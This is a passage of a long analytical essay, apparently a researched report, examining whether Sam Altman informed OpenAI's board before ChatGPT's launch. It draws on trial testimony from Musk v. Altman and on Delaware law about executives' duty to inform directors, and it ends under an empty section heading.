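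Altman also said that OpenAI had "of course talked a lot with our board about a release plan". The *Evaluation* treats his answer as accepting Toner's claim and explaining it, probably rightly, since he had an obvious opportunity to say that he told the board about ChatGPT and did not. But he may have been claiming that the board was partly informed. If the plan covered a series of releases that included a chatbot, the directors had heard something relevant, even if nobody gave them a date. His next sentences suggest instead that the plan was for GPT-4, a different product, since he went on to say that OpenAI had long since finished training that model and was working out how to release it gradually. A plan for GPT-4 would also fit what Nathan Labenz heard that autumn from a director who had seen a demonstration of the model.

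Taylor and Summers did not say that the directors had been told about ChatGPT before its release, which is some evidence for Toner's claim. They had overseen the WilmerHale review, and the firm had briefed their committee several times. If they had known of an email telling the board about ChatGPT, they could have answered her by mentioning it. The inference is not strong, because WilmerHale may never have looked into the point, or the two men may have been reluctant to disclose documents from a confidential inquiry. D'Angelo had been an outside director at the launch and was still on the board in May 2024, so he could have contradicted Toner from his own knowledge, but he did not sign the reply.

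Taylor and Summers had no direct knowledge of the launch, because neither was a director in 2022. They said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" over six months of nearly daily contact. Their experience is relevant to whether OpenAI's new board could work with him, but it has little bearing on what he told a different board a year before they arrived, especially since he had in the meantime lost his job for a lack of candour and had good reason to be careful.

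### Whether the launch was too small to mention

Andrew Mayne, a former OpenAI employee, defended the company, saying he was "confused as to why this was such a big deal" given that the base model was already public and ChatGPT was a safer version of it. A company that frequently fine-tunes its models cannot tell its directors about every new version. OpenAI's directors were part-time, and a board that is told everything will overlook what matters. Executives therefore have to choose what to report, and on this view they don't need to report an improved version of a product already on sale.

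Staff who expected only a few tens of thousands of users also had no particular reason to think of the board. The *Evaluation* warns about hindsight as well. Toner's remark is startling because ChatGPT became one of the most successful products in history, and the *Evaluation* considers it a bit unfair to hold this against Altman when everyone agrees that the success was unexpected. If ChatGPT had attracted 50,000 users and OpenAI had taken it offline in the spring, Toner would hardly have chosen it as her first example, though the directors would have had the same notice.

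Hindsight may also have affected memory, a problem for Toner's side that the 2024 debate mostly missed. If the launch seemed unimportant, a director could have forgotten being told about it as easily as an executive could have forgotten to mention it. Someone might have brought up a chat demo near the end of a call in the autumn of 2022, and no one would necessarily remember it eighteen months later. But Toner specifically recalls finding out on Twitter, and people tend to remember surprises.

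The *Evaluation* concludes that Toner's claim is true but "not clearly a big deal". It argues that showing misconduct would require evidence that Altman broke clear expectations set by the board, and that no such evidence was public. That is a sensible test of whether he broke a rule, but it is too strict as a test of candour, because no board can write down beforehand everything it would want to hear about. This is one reason a board needs a chief executive who will use his judgement about what to pass on.

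In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed an anonymous post on X that had made the same argument as Mayne about the existing model. Marcus wrote that the API was a tool for programmers, whereas ChatGPT was a consumer product that gave a false impression of being human by typing out its answers word by word. He added that ChatGPT, rather than the API, had led the philosopher Daniel Dennett to write about the dangers of counterfeit people. Marcus concluded that the board should have known ChatGPT was "in the works".

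His distinction holds up, since the main change on 30 November was the audience. The part about counterfeit people is more open to the charge of hindsight, because Dennett was reacting to a product that was already famous. But OpenAI did not need to foresee ChatGPT's popularity to know that it was about to offer a conversational machine to anyone with an internet connection. That was arguably interesting to a nonprofit whose stated purpose was to ensure that AI benefits humanity, however many people used ChatGPT.

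The low forecasts also matter less because telling the board would have taken so little effort. A two-line email would have been enough, saying that OpenAI was putting a chat version of GPT-3.5 on the web at the end of the month and expected modest interest. The smaller the launch, the weaker the case that Altman had to tell the board, but a small launch is also very easy to mention. Low expectations would therefore explain well why he might not have thought to tell the board, but they are a much weaker reason for deciding not to.

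A million people signed up within five days of ChatGPT's release, and from then on nobody at OpenAI could have thought the launch too minor to tell the board about. Toner did not say on the podcast whether or when Altman wrote to the directors after they had seen the news on Twitter. A prompt and full account in the first week of December would suggest that not telling them beforehand was an oversight. It would look worse if the directors had to ask for one.

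### One omission or a pattern

Marcus's main complaint against Taylor and Summers was that they had answered the wrong charge. They argued at length against the allegation that safety concerns had made it necessary to replace Altman. In the Reuters report *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*, Kachwala described their article as a rebuttal of that allegation. But the old board had given a lack of candour as its reason, and Marcus observed that Taylor and Summers never used the word "candour". He was right about this, but he separated safety from candour a little too neatly, since one of Toner's examples concerned both: Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes.

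Marcus went too far when he wrote that one could "safely conclude" from the WilmerHale summary that Altman's actions had played some part in the breakdown of trust. They very likely had, but OpenAI wrote only that trust had broken down, which can happen when one person deceives another or when one is too suspicious of the other.

Showing that the launch was minor does not answer the charge if the real charge is a pattern. Toner had already conceded that each case might have an innocent explanation, but she argued that the explanations became hard to believe as they accumulated. Her argument has some merit, because a director who keeps finding out about things from other people will eventually stop putting it down to chance.

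Outsiders saw only the examples that Toner picked. If an honest but disorganised chief executive forgets to tell the board about one matter in five, and fifty reportable matters come up over a few years, he will forget about ten, and a former director could truthfully list four of them on a podcast. To tell carelessness from concealment, one would have to know what Altman did report during the same period, and whether the matters he left out tended to be those that would have caused him difficulty. The ownership of the Startup Fund seems like one that might have. ChatGPT is less clear, because a director could have asked awkward questions about the hurried testing, but by most accounts the staff thought they were releasing a curiosity. Toner also had reason to remember the bad examples, having lost her seat in the dispute, and Hetzner acknowledged that her remarks, taken in isolation, could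 look like "sour grapes".

Toner's case did not depend entirely on Altman's motives, however. She described the chief executive as the board's "main conduit to the company". If he left something out, the directors were equally uninformed whether he had forgotten or had decided not to tell them. That supports her claim that the board could not oversee the company properly. It supports the decision to fire him less directly, because a board can also deal with a forgetful chief executive by requiring him to report every release. Toner did not say whether the structures and processes that the directors had been trying to set up before October 2023 included such a rule.

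## Later accounts and sworn testimony

In 2024 the claim that nobody had told the board about ChatGPT rested on Toner's account. In May 2026 a second outside director, Shivon Zilis, told a jury under oath that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT without telling the directors, and that they had complained about it. Zilis had left the board before Altman's dismissal.

She was a witness in Musk v. Altman, in which Elon Musk accused Altman and Brockman of taking his $38 million in donations for a charity and then turning the charity into a business. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay $150 billion for the benefit of OpenAI's charitable arm, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The launch of ChatGPT, which Musk was not suing over, came up because he was also trying to prove that OpenAI had concealed critical decisions from its board,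 as the Daily Journal explained.

The trial opened in federal court in Oakland at the end of April. *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026), a notice on the website of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the address of a live audio stream beginning on 4 May. Reporters wrote down the testimony as they heard it, and their versions of Zilis's most important sentence differ in meaning.

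### When the board complained

Musk's lawyers called Zilis to testify on 6 May. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) gives the fullest version of her remark. She said that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about "that whole massive thing happening without any ...". She also said it was the first concern about Altman that she had raised internally.

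Khaleej Times linked the same remark to turmoil "as the company prepared for" the release, which suggests that the directors objected beforehand. If they had, somebody must have told them about the release in advance, and Toner's claim would be false.

The fuller wording makes that very unlikely. The directors were objecting that nobody had communicated with them, which they could hardly have done before hearing of the launch. "That whole massive thing happening" also sounds like someone looking back on ChatGPT's success. Business Insider, as quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, reported that Zilis was upset that Altman had rolled out ChatGPT without involving the board. A Verge entry, reposted by AIChief as *Zilis says she had concerns about Altman*, adds that the matter came up in a board meeting.

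So the complaint almost certainly came after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, and must have come before Zilis left the board in 2023. The directors could have complained before the release only if they had heard a rumour of it and objected that nobody had told them officially, and Zilis doesn't say that in any of these accounts.

The complaint matters more for judging what Altman did next than for judging the launch. The 2024 *Evaluation* of Toner's interview argued that showing misconduct would require evidence that Altman had broken clear expectations set by the board. A complaint from all the outside directors would have set such an expectation, but only for later releases. Toner did not mention a complaint in her brief remarks about ChatGPT on the podcast, which is a little surprising, since it would have helped her case.

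Zilis presumably meant the outside directors when she referred to the "entire board", since Altman was also on the board. The outside directors included Hoffman, D'Angelo and Hurd, whom Toner's "we" may not have covered and who do not appear in the reported testimony about the launch. But a director who had heard about ChatGPT privately could still have joined the protest. The AIChief entry refers to the "broad release" of ChatGPT, so some directors may have known that OpenAI was testing a chatbot, although "broad" may be the reporter's word.

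### Zilis's ties to Musk

Zilis had a clear interest in the case, because any testimony that made Altman look secretive helped Musk. She is an executive at Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, and has four children with him. She told the court that they live together when travelling and when he is in Austin, according to Fortune (2026). ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that she began as Musk's co-plaintiff and dropped out at her own request before the trial. His lawyers were also representing her.

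OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy cross-examined Zilis at length. According to Local News Matters, Eddy repeatedly used excerpts from Zilis's deposition to show that her answers had changed. At one point Zilis said she had reviewed the documents many times since her deposition, so she now recalled messages she had not remembered then. "Your long-lost memories have since been recovered," Eddy replied. When shown a text she had sent Musk about the Microsoft deal, Zilis said it was "not in my neurons".

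This is a good reason not to rely on Zilis for exact wording or dates. But the reported cross-examination covered other subjects, including Musk's plan to fold OpenAI into Tesla, his attempts to recruit its staff, and her votes for the Microsoft deals of 2021 and 2023. None of these accounts describes Eddy challenging what Zilis said about ChatGPT.

Eddy had reason to challenge Zilis's account if she could. She was using old messages against Zilis, and the exhibits included at least one text from Zilis to Altman. A message in which Altman told Zilis about ChatGPT before the launch would have badly embarrassed Zilis. But OpenAI's lawyers may have thought the subject wasn't worth the time in a case about charitable money, so the lack of a challenge only modestly supports her account.

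She was also on much better terms with Altman in 2022 than the lawsuit suggests. Brockman testified that some directors had wanted to remove her over her connection with Musk, but that he and Altman voted to let her stay (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial*). After the board fired Altman, she texted him that she cared about him as a person. If she complained about the launch that winter, she was complaining about a friend who had recently helped her keep her seat, so she had little reason to invent a grievance. By 2026, she had more reason to exaggerate one.

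Zilis's position on the board also suggests a possible reason for Altman's silence, though there is little evidence for it and nobody seems to have offered it in court. By November 2022 Altman knew that she had children with Musk. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026) reported his testimony that she had told him Musk was more involved than they had originally intended. OpenAI later alleged that Zilis had known about Musk's plans for a competing company before they were public. A chief executive worried about competitors might hesitate to send launch plans to a board that included her. But Altman could have told the other five outside directors, and he testified that he had kept her on the board to stay friendly with Musk.

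### Toner's and McCauley's depositions

The jury watched Toner's video deposition later the same day. Her remarks about the Twitter screenshots and about being used to a poorly informed board come from that deposition. According to Robertson and colleagues, she added that this lack of information had led her to believe that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". This goes further than her podcast remark because it is a conclusion about his motives, which she based on a series of incidents and not on the launch alone.

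Toner and Zilis gave different accounts of the background. Toner joined the board in late 2021 and within a year expected to be told little. Zilis had been a director since 2020, yet this was the first concern she raised. Both accounts could be right, because Zilis's friendships with the founders may have kept her better informed.

Local News Matters, whose trial reports Piedmont Exedra republishes, links Toner's remark about a poorly informed board to "ChatGPT-4" instead. It reports that Toner was concerned after GPT-4's release that the board "did not know about it beforehand". If that is correct, OpenAI launched an even more important model without telling its directors beforehand.

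The reporter has probably conflated two episodes. The directors knew about GPT-4 months before its release in March 2023. At least one had seen a demonstration by the autumn of 2022, and Altman briefed the board on the model that winter. They may well not have known in advance about ChatGPT, or about Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India, which the reporter mentions later in the same sentence. The Daily Journal and Robertson and colleagues both connect Toner's remark with ChatGPT.

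It is less clear whether McCauley mentioned the launch. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, a TechCrunch report on her deposition, says Altman did not inform the board about "the decision to launch ChatGPT publicly", in a paragraph about him misleading the directors. But the wording is the reporter's, and the paragraph calls this pattern "widely reported", so the example may have come from earlier news coverage. Piedmont Exedra's detailed account of the same deposition does not mention ChatGPT.

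McCauley said that the nonprofit board's mandate was to oversee the for-profit company beneath it, and that the directors did not trust the information they were getting. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She also described "repeated crisis events" stemming from Altman's behaviour. These are general complaints, and it would be unsafe to count her as a third sworn witness to the lack of notice without seeing her own words about it.

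Toner and McCauley had both voted to fire Altman and had an interest in showing that they were right. Zilis had no such vote to defend, but she had ties to Musk that they lacked. Because Toner and Zilis had different reasons to criticise Altman, their agreement about the launch carries some weight. Their accounts are not entirely independent, since Zilis could have heard Toner's podcast remark, but she could not have learned of the board's complaint from it.

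### Altman and the other insiders

Altman testified in the trial's third week. Lopatto and Field report that he mentioned ChatGPT's release to explain why OpenAI had needed more computing power. They do not report him saying whether the board knew about the release beforehand.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo opened his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he always told the truth. Molo then listed people who had called Altman a liar or a schemer, and after more than ten minutes the judge wanted him to move on. Altman said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Earlier, he had told the jury that he felt badly about "the misunderstandings" with the old board.

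Apparently neither side asked Altman whether he had told the directors about ChatGPT and, if not, why, which is odd. Molo had just presented two witnesses who said that nobody had informed the board, and a direct question would have forced Altman to contradict them or explain himself. Altman's lawyers did ask him about another of Toner's examples, the OpenAI Startup Fund. He said he had held it temporarily because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity, and that anyone else would have faced tax problems. If he had a good answer about ChatGPT, they could have asked him about that too.

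As a defendant, Altman had good reason to deny any damaging claim he could disprove, but he apparently did not deny this one. That is consistent with his 2024 interview, in which he explained why the launch had seemed minor but did not say he had told the board. His silence is weak evidence, though, because witnesses mostly answer the questions lawyers ask, and this was a side issue.

Brockman was a director in 2022 and had worked on ChatGPT, so he would know whether he had told any of the outside directors. His reported testimony dealt with Zilis, his investments and OpenAI's early history. Taylor, who was not a director in 2022, has apparently added nothing to what he wrote in 2024.

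Sutskever was both an insider and one of the people who removed Altman. The published excerpts of his October 2025 deposition, in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, do not cover the launch, but OpenAI's lawyer did ask how long he had been considering Altman's removal. He said "at least a year". He had not thought it feasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman.

That takes his doubts back to about the time of the launch. He very probably knew about ChatGPT, but neither Toner nor Zilis has said that he warned the outside directors. If even a director who wanted Altman gone did not think to mention the chatbot, Altman's failure to mention it looks somewhat more like an ordinary oversight. Sutskever might also have assumed that telling the board was the chief executive's job. (He still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified, and thought the company was probably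 paying his legal fees.)

### The board's minutes

Board minutes would be the best check on Zilis's account, because they might record a protest by all the outside directors. None of the reports on her evidence, or on Toner's, McCauley's or Altman's, describes minutes, an agenda or an email from 2022 about the launch.

The lawyers did have documents from that autumn. Molo asked Altman about an October 2022 text chain in which Musk wrote, "This is a bait and switch". But the texts did not concern ChatGPT, which OpenAI had not yet decided to launch.

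OpenAI also keeps minutes and has used them to answer its critics. Zvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes an April 2026 New Yorker investigation of Altman, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, about a vote on the company's capped-profit structure. According to notes from the time, the director Holden Karnofsky voted against it, but the minutes listed him as abstaining. OpenAI gave the magazine the minutes in response. It could presumably do the same for the winter of 2022–23 if it wanted to show that the board had been told or had never complained. But it may not want to release records in response to every accusation, and minutes that confirmed Zilis's story would not help its case.

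The New Yorker article also makes it less likely that the WilmerHale review determined whether the board was told about ChatGPT before its release. As Zvi reads the article, the inquiry focused on narrow claims of possible crimes. Altman told the magazine he believed that all the directors who joined after his reinstatement had been briefed orally on the findings, but a person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie".

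### GPT-4 in India and GPT-4 Turbo

Other releases that are easy to confuse with ChatGPT's came up both at the trial and in the New Yorker article. Those discussions concerned the deployment safety board, the review panel that OpenAI had created with Microsoft. Getting the panel's approval for a model and informing the nonprofit's directors were separate steps, and neither could replace the other.

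| Release | Complaint about Altman | Role of the deployment safety board |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | He gave the nonprofit board no advance notice | Not part of the reported complaint |
| Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, reported for winter 2022 | He briefed the nonprofit board at length without mentioning the test | Microsoft went ahead without its approval |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | He told the nonprofit board that the model needed no safety review | It did not review the model, according to Toner |

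Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India is the episode closest in time to ChatGPT's release. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, describes a winter 2022 briefing at which Altman told the directors that the joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to mention that Microsoft had run the India test without the committee's approval.

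McCauley found out by chance when an employee pulled her aside as she was leaving a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India, according to the New Yorker passage that Zvi quotes. The magazine calls the model "an early version of ChatGPT", which could lead readers to mistake this for the launch Toner had complained about. Hagey identifies the model as GPT-4.

GPT-4 was not ready for outside testers until August 2022, so "winter 2022" presumably means the end of that year. The directors would then have had a long briefing within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. If it took place shortly before the launch, Altman spent hours with the directors and did not mention ChatGPT. A December briefing might have been the meeting at which they protested, though no account connects the two.

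The Indian test is better evidence of a lack of candour than the launch is. Microsoft had gone ahead without a required review, and Altman was already talking to the directors about safety approvals for the same model. If he knew about the test by then, his reason for not mentioning it cannot have been that he expected few people to use the product. At least one employee also thought a director should be told about the test.

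The complaint about GPT-4 Turbo is that Altman said something false. According to Local News Matters, Toner testified that OpenAI released the model without a review by the deployment safety board, and that Altman had told the directors it didn't need one. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the panel, as Futurism's *Under Oath* reported. But she said her problem with him was the chaos he created, not safety, and she had wanted him back as chief executive.

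Some of the other evidence about GPT-4 Turbo is second-hand. Sutskever included the episode in the 52-page memo he sent to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo before the dismissal, and his screenshots for that section came from Murati. When Eddy asked him at Sutskever's deposition whether the model had gone through the deployment safety board, he said he did not know. He had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the OpenAI executive whose opinion Altman had allegedly misrepresented. Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

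On this point the evidence about ChatGPT is better, because Toner and Zilis were describing what they themselves had or had not been told. But the accusation is also milder. In the reports of the trial, no witness says that OpenAI skipped a required review of ChatGPT or that Altman told the directors something false about it.

### The verdict

The jury found for OpenAI and Altman on 18 May 2026, concluding that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it as the court's own that same day and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Musk said he would appeal.

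The jurors found that Musk had missed the deadline for bringing his claim under the statute of limitations, so they did not need to decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity or whether Altman had kept things from his directors. Their verdict therefore does not show whether they believed what Zilis and Toner said about ChatGPT.

A verdict on the merits would probably not have settled whether the board was told, either. Musk was suing over what had happened to a charity's assets. He had left the board in 2018, so OpenAI did not need to tell him about the 2022 launch. The jury heard about ChatGPT as evidence bearing on Altman's honesty and the nonprofit's control of its business. ABC News reported that the judge had already warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI. Appeal courts do not normally hear witnesses again, so an appeal is unlikely to produce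 new testimony from Altman, or any at all from Hoffman, D'Angelo or Hurd.

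## What the law expected executives to tell the board

In November 2022, Delaware law gave Altman a general duty to keep OpenAI's directors informed, but it had no rule about product releases. On the facts known at the time, he probably should have told the outside directors about ChatGPT, though a lawyer could reasonably argue the opposite. A court would very probably not have held him liable for not telling them. The directors also had a duty to make sure that important news reached them, and they may have done too little to meet it.

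### Which law applied

OpenAI has its offices in California, but its nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware, and American courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to the duties officers and directors owe a corporation. Delaware has no separate code for nonprofits, so its General Corporation Law covers both charities and businesses. That law leaves judges to define most of the duties of officers. Most of the relevant decisions are therefore about companies with stockholders, and a lawyer has to adapt them to a charity.

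Delaware judges also separate what an officer ought to do from how badly he must fail before he is liable. The gap is wide, so showing that an officer should have told the board something does not show that he could have lost a lawsuit over it.

### The duty to inform

An officer is an agent, meaning somebody who acts on behalf of another person or body, the principal, and under its control. The main summary of American agency law is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006). It is not a statute, but judges often follow it. Section 8.11 contains the duty to pass on information, and the Delaware Court of Chancery quoted it in full in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023). In outline, it works as follows:

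1. The agent must make a reasonable effort to give the principal certain facts, including some that he does not know but should.
2. The duty covers facts that he has reason to know the principal would want, as well as facts that are material to his duties to the principal.
3. The principal can widen or narrow the duty by making clear what it wants to hear.
4. The agent need not pass on a fact if doing so would violate a superior duty to somebody else.

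The corporation is the principal, but a chief executive reports to its board, so in practice he owes the information to the directors.

The duty applies whether or not the board has a vote. An officer can breach it without meaning to hide anything, because an agent who never thinks of telling his principal may have failed to make a reasonable effort.

Delaware courts had applied this duty to officers for years before ChatGPT's release in 2022, so Altman could not have argued that it was new. A 2009 decision, *Triton Construction*, applied the duty to facts that officers should know might affect their principals' decisions. In *Hampshire Group v. Kuttner* (2010), the Court of Chancery held that officers must disclose material information about the affairs in their charge to a superior officer or the board.

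Some legislatures have put a similar duty into their statutes. Many start from model acts that American Bar Association committees draft, in which section 8.42 covers officers. According to Business Law Today, the drafters based the current nonprofit act largely on the business act. The District of Columbia's *Standards of conduct for officers* imposes nearly the same duty to inform on nonprofit officers as the District's code imposes on officers of business corporations. But not every nonprofit statute includes this duty.

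| Text | Did it govern OpenAI? | What an officer must tell the board |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement, section 8.11 | Not a statute, but Delaware courts follow it | Facts he knows or should know, if he has reason to know the board would want them |
| Code of the District of Columbia, nonprofits | No | Information he knows, if he also knows it is material to the board |
| Alabama Code, nonprofits | No | The same as in the District of Columbia |
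| Vermont Statutes' *Standards of conduct for officers*, nonprofits | No | No express duty to inform |

The statutes in the District and Alabama require less of an officer than the Restatement does. ChatGPT concerned OpenAI's affairs, Altman knew about it, and it fell within his job. But the statutes also require the officer to know that the information is material to the board, and a chief executive who sincerely considered the release a small experiment would not have known that. Under the Restatement, it is enough that he had reason to know the directors would want to hear about it.

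The District's wording also helps show who at OpenAI had to inform whom. An officer must inform the superior officer or board he reports to, so if John Schulman reported to Altman, discussing the launch with him would have been enough. Informing the board would have fallen to Altman, since only he reported to it.

But Brockman and Sutskever were also directors. The Revised Code of Washington's *Standards of conduct for directors* requires a nonprofit's directors to share any information they know is material to the board's decisions or oversight, unless the other directors already have it. The District of Columbia has a similar rule. Delaware's statute does not, although a Delaware judge might find much the same obligation in a director's general duty of loyalty.

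### Officers who fail to report upward

In the McDonald's case, stockholders sued David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources. They alleged that he had let a culture of sexual harassment develop and had harassed employees himself. Fairhurst argued that only directors have a duty of oversight. On 26 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster rejected that argument.

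Laster held that officers must try in good faith to set up systems that gather information they can pass to the board. They must also deal with warning signs in their own area or report them upward. He noted that boards meet roughly six to ten times a year, while senior officers are involved continuously. Laster wrote that an officer who told the board he had no obligation to gather information and report to it would not keep the job for long.

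Laster acknowledged that no Delaware court had previously held explicitly that officers owe a duty of oversight, so Altman could argue that this part of the law was unsettled when OpenAI released ChatGPT. That argument would not help him much with the duty to inform, which rests on the older agency cases.

The court dismissed the stockholders' lawsuit on 1 March 2023, as Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reported. The claim against Fairhurst failed because the stockholders had not first asked the board to sue him and had no adequate excuse, so the court did not have to revisit what officers owe. The January ruling on that question is only a trial court's opinion, from a stage when the judge had to assume that the allegations were true.

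Even on Laster's view, an officer is liable for poor oversight only if he acted in bad faith, meaning that he consciously failed to try to set up a reporting system or consciously ignored warning signs. The case was also very different from a product launch, since the stockholders described years of misconduct, two rounds of coordinated complaints to a federal agency and a strike across several cities.

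The standard for failing to pass on information is a little lower. *Hampshire* requires gross negligence or disloyalty, but in Delaware corporate law gross negligence means something close to recklessness. In 2005, a federal appeals court let a claim go forward against officers of Tower Air, an airline, who had allegedly ignored reports of faulty aircraft maintenance. But the court was "less sure" that they had acted irrationally or inattentively by not reporting the problems to the directors, and it left that point open. A claim over failing to tell directors about a free chatbot would be much harder to make than one about unsafe aircraft.

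### What the directors had to arrange for themselves

A board may leave product decisions to its managers. According to the American Law Institute, an agent has authority to act if he reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants him to act. Neither OpenAI's 2019 rules nor its 2022 tax return required a board vote on releases, so Altman could reasonably have believed that he and his staff had authority to launch ChatGPT.

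But directors who delegate decisions still have to oversee the people making them. The leading case is *Caremark* (1996), about a health-care company that had faced criminal charges over payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen wrote that a corporation needs a reporting system reasonably designed to give its management and board timely, accurate information about legal compliance and business performance. According to Cadwalader's *The Ramifications of the Delaware Court of Chancery's McDonald's Decision*, directors must also monitor the system so they can address warning signs.

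The Delaware Supreme Court applied this duty in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a lawsuit over three deaths that occurred after Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream spread listeria. The stockholders alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no regular discussion of food safety, and no procedure requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received worrying test results that never reached the directors. The court let the lawsuit proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream, and the directors had apparently made no effort to set up a board-level system for monitoring it.

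The safety of its models was about as central to OpenAI as clean ice cream was to Blue Bell. If the directors had no regular way of learning about new releases, they were partly responsible for the failure over ChatGPT. Even without knowing that ChatGPT existed, they could have asked the executives for a list of planned releases before each meeting. No public evidence shows that they did.

A claim against the directors would still have been weak, because they were getting some information. At least one outside director had seen a demonstration of GPT-4, and Altman briefed the board on that model at length in the winter of 2022. In a 2016 bankruptcy case that Laster discusses, a court wrote that directors who have tried to set up a reporting system deserve substantial deference about its design. Blue Bell also had to follow food safety laws, whereas the United States had no comparable rules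 for chatbots in 2022. Lawyers disagree about how far *Caremark* applies beyond legal compliance, and OpenAI's directors could have argued that it did not cover the release of an unregulated product.

Directors may also rely in good faith on an officer if they have no reason to know that he is failing them. Toner's testimony weakens this defence. She said she had become used to the board not being informed, and if that was already true by November 2022, she had reason to ask for more. By her account, the directors tried to set up better processes the following year, which suggests that they saw the problem but had not solved it before the launch.

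None of this excuses Altman, who had a duty to inform the board with or without a reporting rule. At Blue Bell, too, the managers kept silent and the board failed to ask, and both were part of the problem.

### Materiality at a charity

Information is material to a board if it is important enough to affect what the directors would ask, decide or oversee. At an ordinary business, material information usually concerns money, safety or legal trouble. By that standard, the launch of ChatGPT looked minor because the product was free and used a model that OpenAI was already selling, and the staff expected few users.

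But OpenAI's directors were there to protect a charitable mission. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a dispute over a family foundation, the Delaware Supreme Court held that the people who control a charitable corporation have a special duty to advance its charitable goals. Directors with that duty will want some facts that a business's directors could ignore. The agency test already covers those facts, because it depends on what the particular principal would wish to know.

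Suppose a medical charity has been supplying a drug to hospitals and decides to give it free to anyone who walks in. The directors would surely want to hear about it, even though the drug is the same and the giveaway brings in no revenue, because the change affects who takes the drug and who supervises them. The release of ChatGPT was similar, since it gave the general public technology that had previously gone to paying developers.

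OpenAI had treated access to its earlier models as an important question. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* reports that the company released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 and offered GPT-3 only through a paid subscription in 2020. A director who knew this history could reasonably have expected to be told that OpenAI was opening a chatbot to everyone.

Not everything related to the mission can be material, though. Nearly all of OpenAI's work had something to do with making AI benefit humanity, so a lawyer for Altman would say that a test based on the mission alone would require him to report every experiment. The best answer is that ChatGPT, unlike most experiments, changed who could use the technology.

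Charitable status also does not make liability much easier to prove. According to the South Carolina Legislature's official comment on section 8.30 of a model nonprofit act, the section holds directors to corporate standards and displaces any stricter rules for trustees. A Delaware court took a similar approach in *Oberly*. The mission therefore has more effect on which facts matter than on how badly a person must behave before a court will step in.

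### David Schizer's evidence

The jury in Musk's lawsuit heard one expert, David Schizer, on what nonprofit boards should expect from their executives. Musk's lawyers had hired Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who had run a nonprofit with more than a thousand employees for three years. He had never testified as an expert before. According to Piedmont Exedra, he charged $1,500 an hour and estimated he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 so far.

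Schizer gave his opinion of facts that Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, hoped to prove. He assumed they were true and did not investigate what had happened at OpenAI. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer answered that a board cannot accept such conduct, even if the model turns out to be safe, because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. He also considered it unacceptable for Altman not to give the board complete and reliable information.

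He measured all this against the customary practices of nonprofits. Custom can help a court decide what a careful officer would do, but a nonprofit can depart from it without breaking the law. Most of Molo's questions were instead about whether OpenAI's nonprofit had received fair value in its 2023 deal with Microsoft and the 2025 restructuring.

Piedmont Exedra does not report any comment by Schizer on the launch of ChatGPT. His opinion about GPT-4 Turbo does not apply to that launch, because no witness has alleged a skipped review or a false statement about ChatGPT. His remark about complete information is more relevant, but it is very general, and he is not reported to have explained how a chief executive should decide which releases to mention to the board.

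Microsoft's lawyer Randall Jackson attacked Schizer's expertise, suggesting that he knew nothing about AI and could not value OpenAI's technology. Schizer replied that he did not need to understand AI to know a nonprofit board's responsibilities. That was a fair answer about boards in general, but deciding whether a particular release matters to a nonprofit's mission takes some knowledge of the product.

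OpenAI called three experts to answer him, and Local News Matters summarised their evidence:

- Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer, said that 92% of the 100 largest US charities had for-profit subsidiaries. In most cases he examined, the charity had less control over its subsidiary than OpenAI's nonprofit had.
- John Coates, a Harvard law professor, said that Schizer was repeatedly wrong and had given some opinions without any quantitative analysis. He disputed the claim that the nonprofit's deals had been unfair.
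- Louis Dudney, a forensic accountant, traced Musk's donations and testified that OpenAI had spent them on its mission.

According to reports, none of them discussed what Altman should have told the board. The point was a side issue and each side had limited hours, so the omission is not a concession. Hemel's evidence slightly weakens Altman's position on this point, because if OpenAI's nonprofit had unusually strong control over its business, its directors had more use for news about the business than most charity boards would.

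### Applying the duties to the launch

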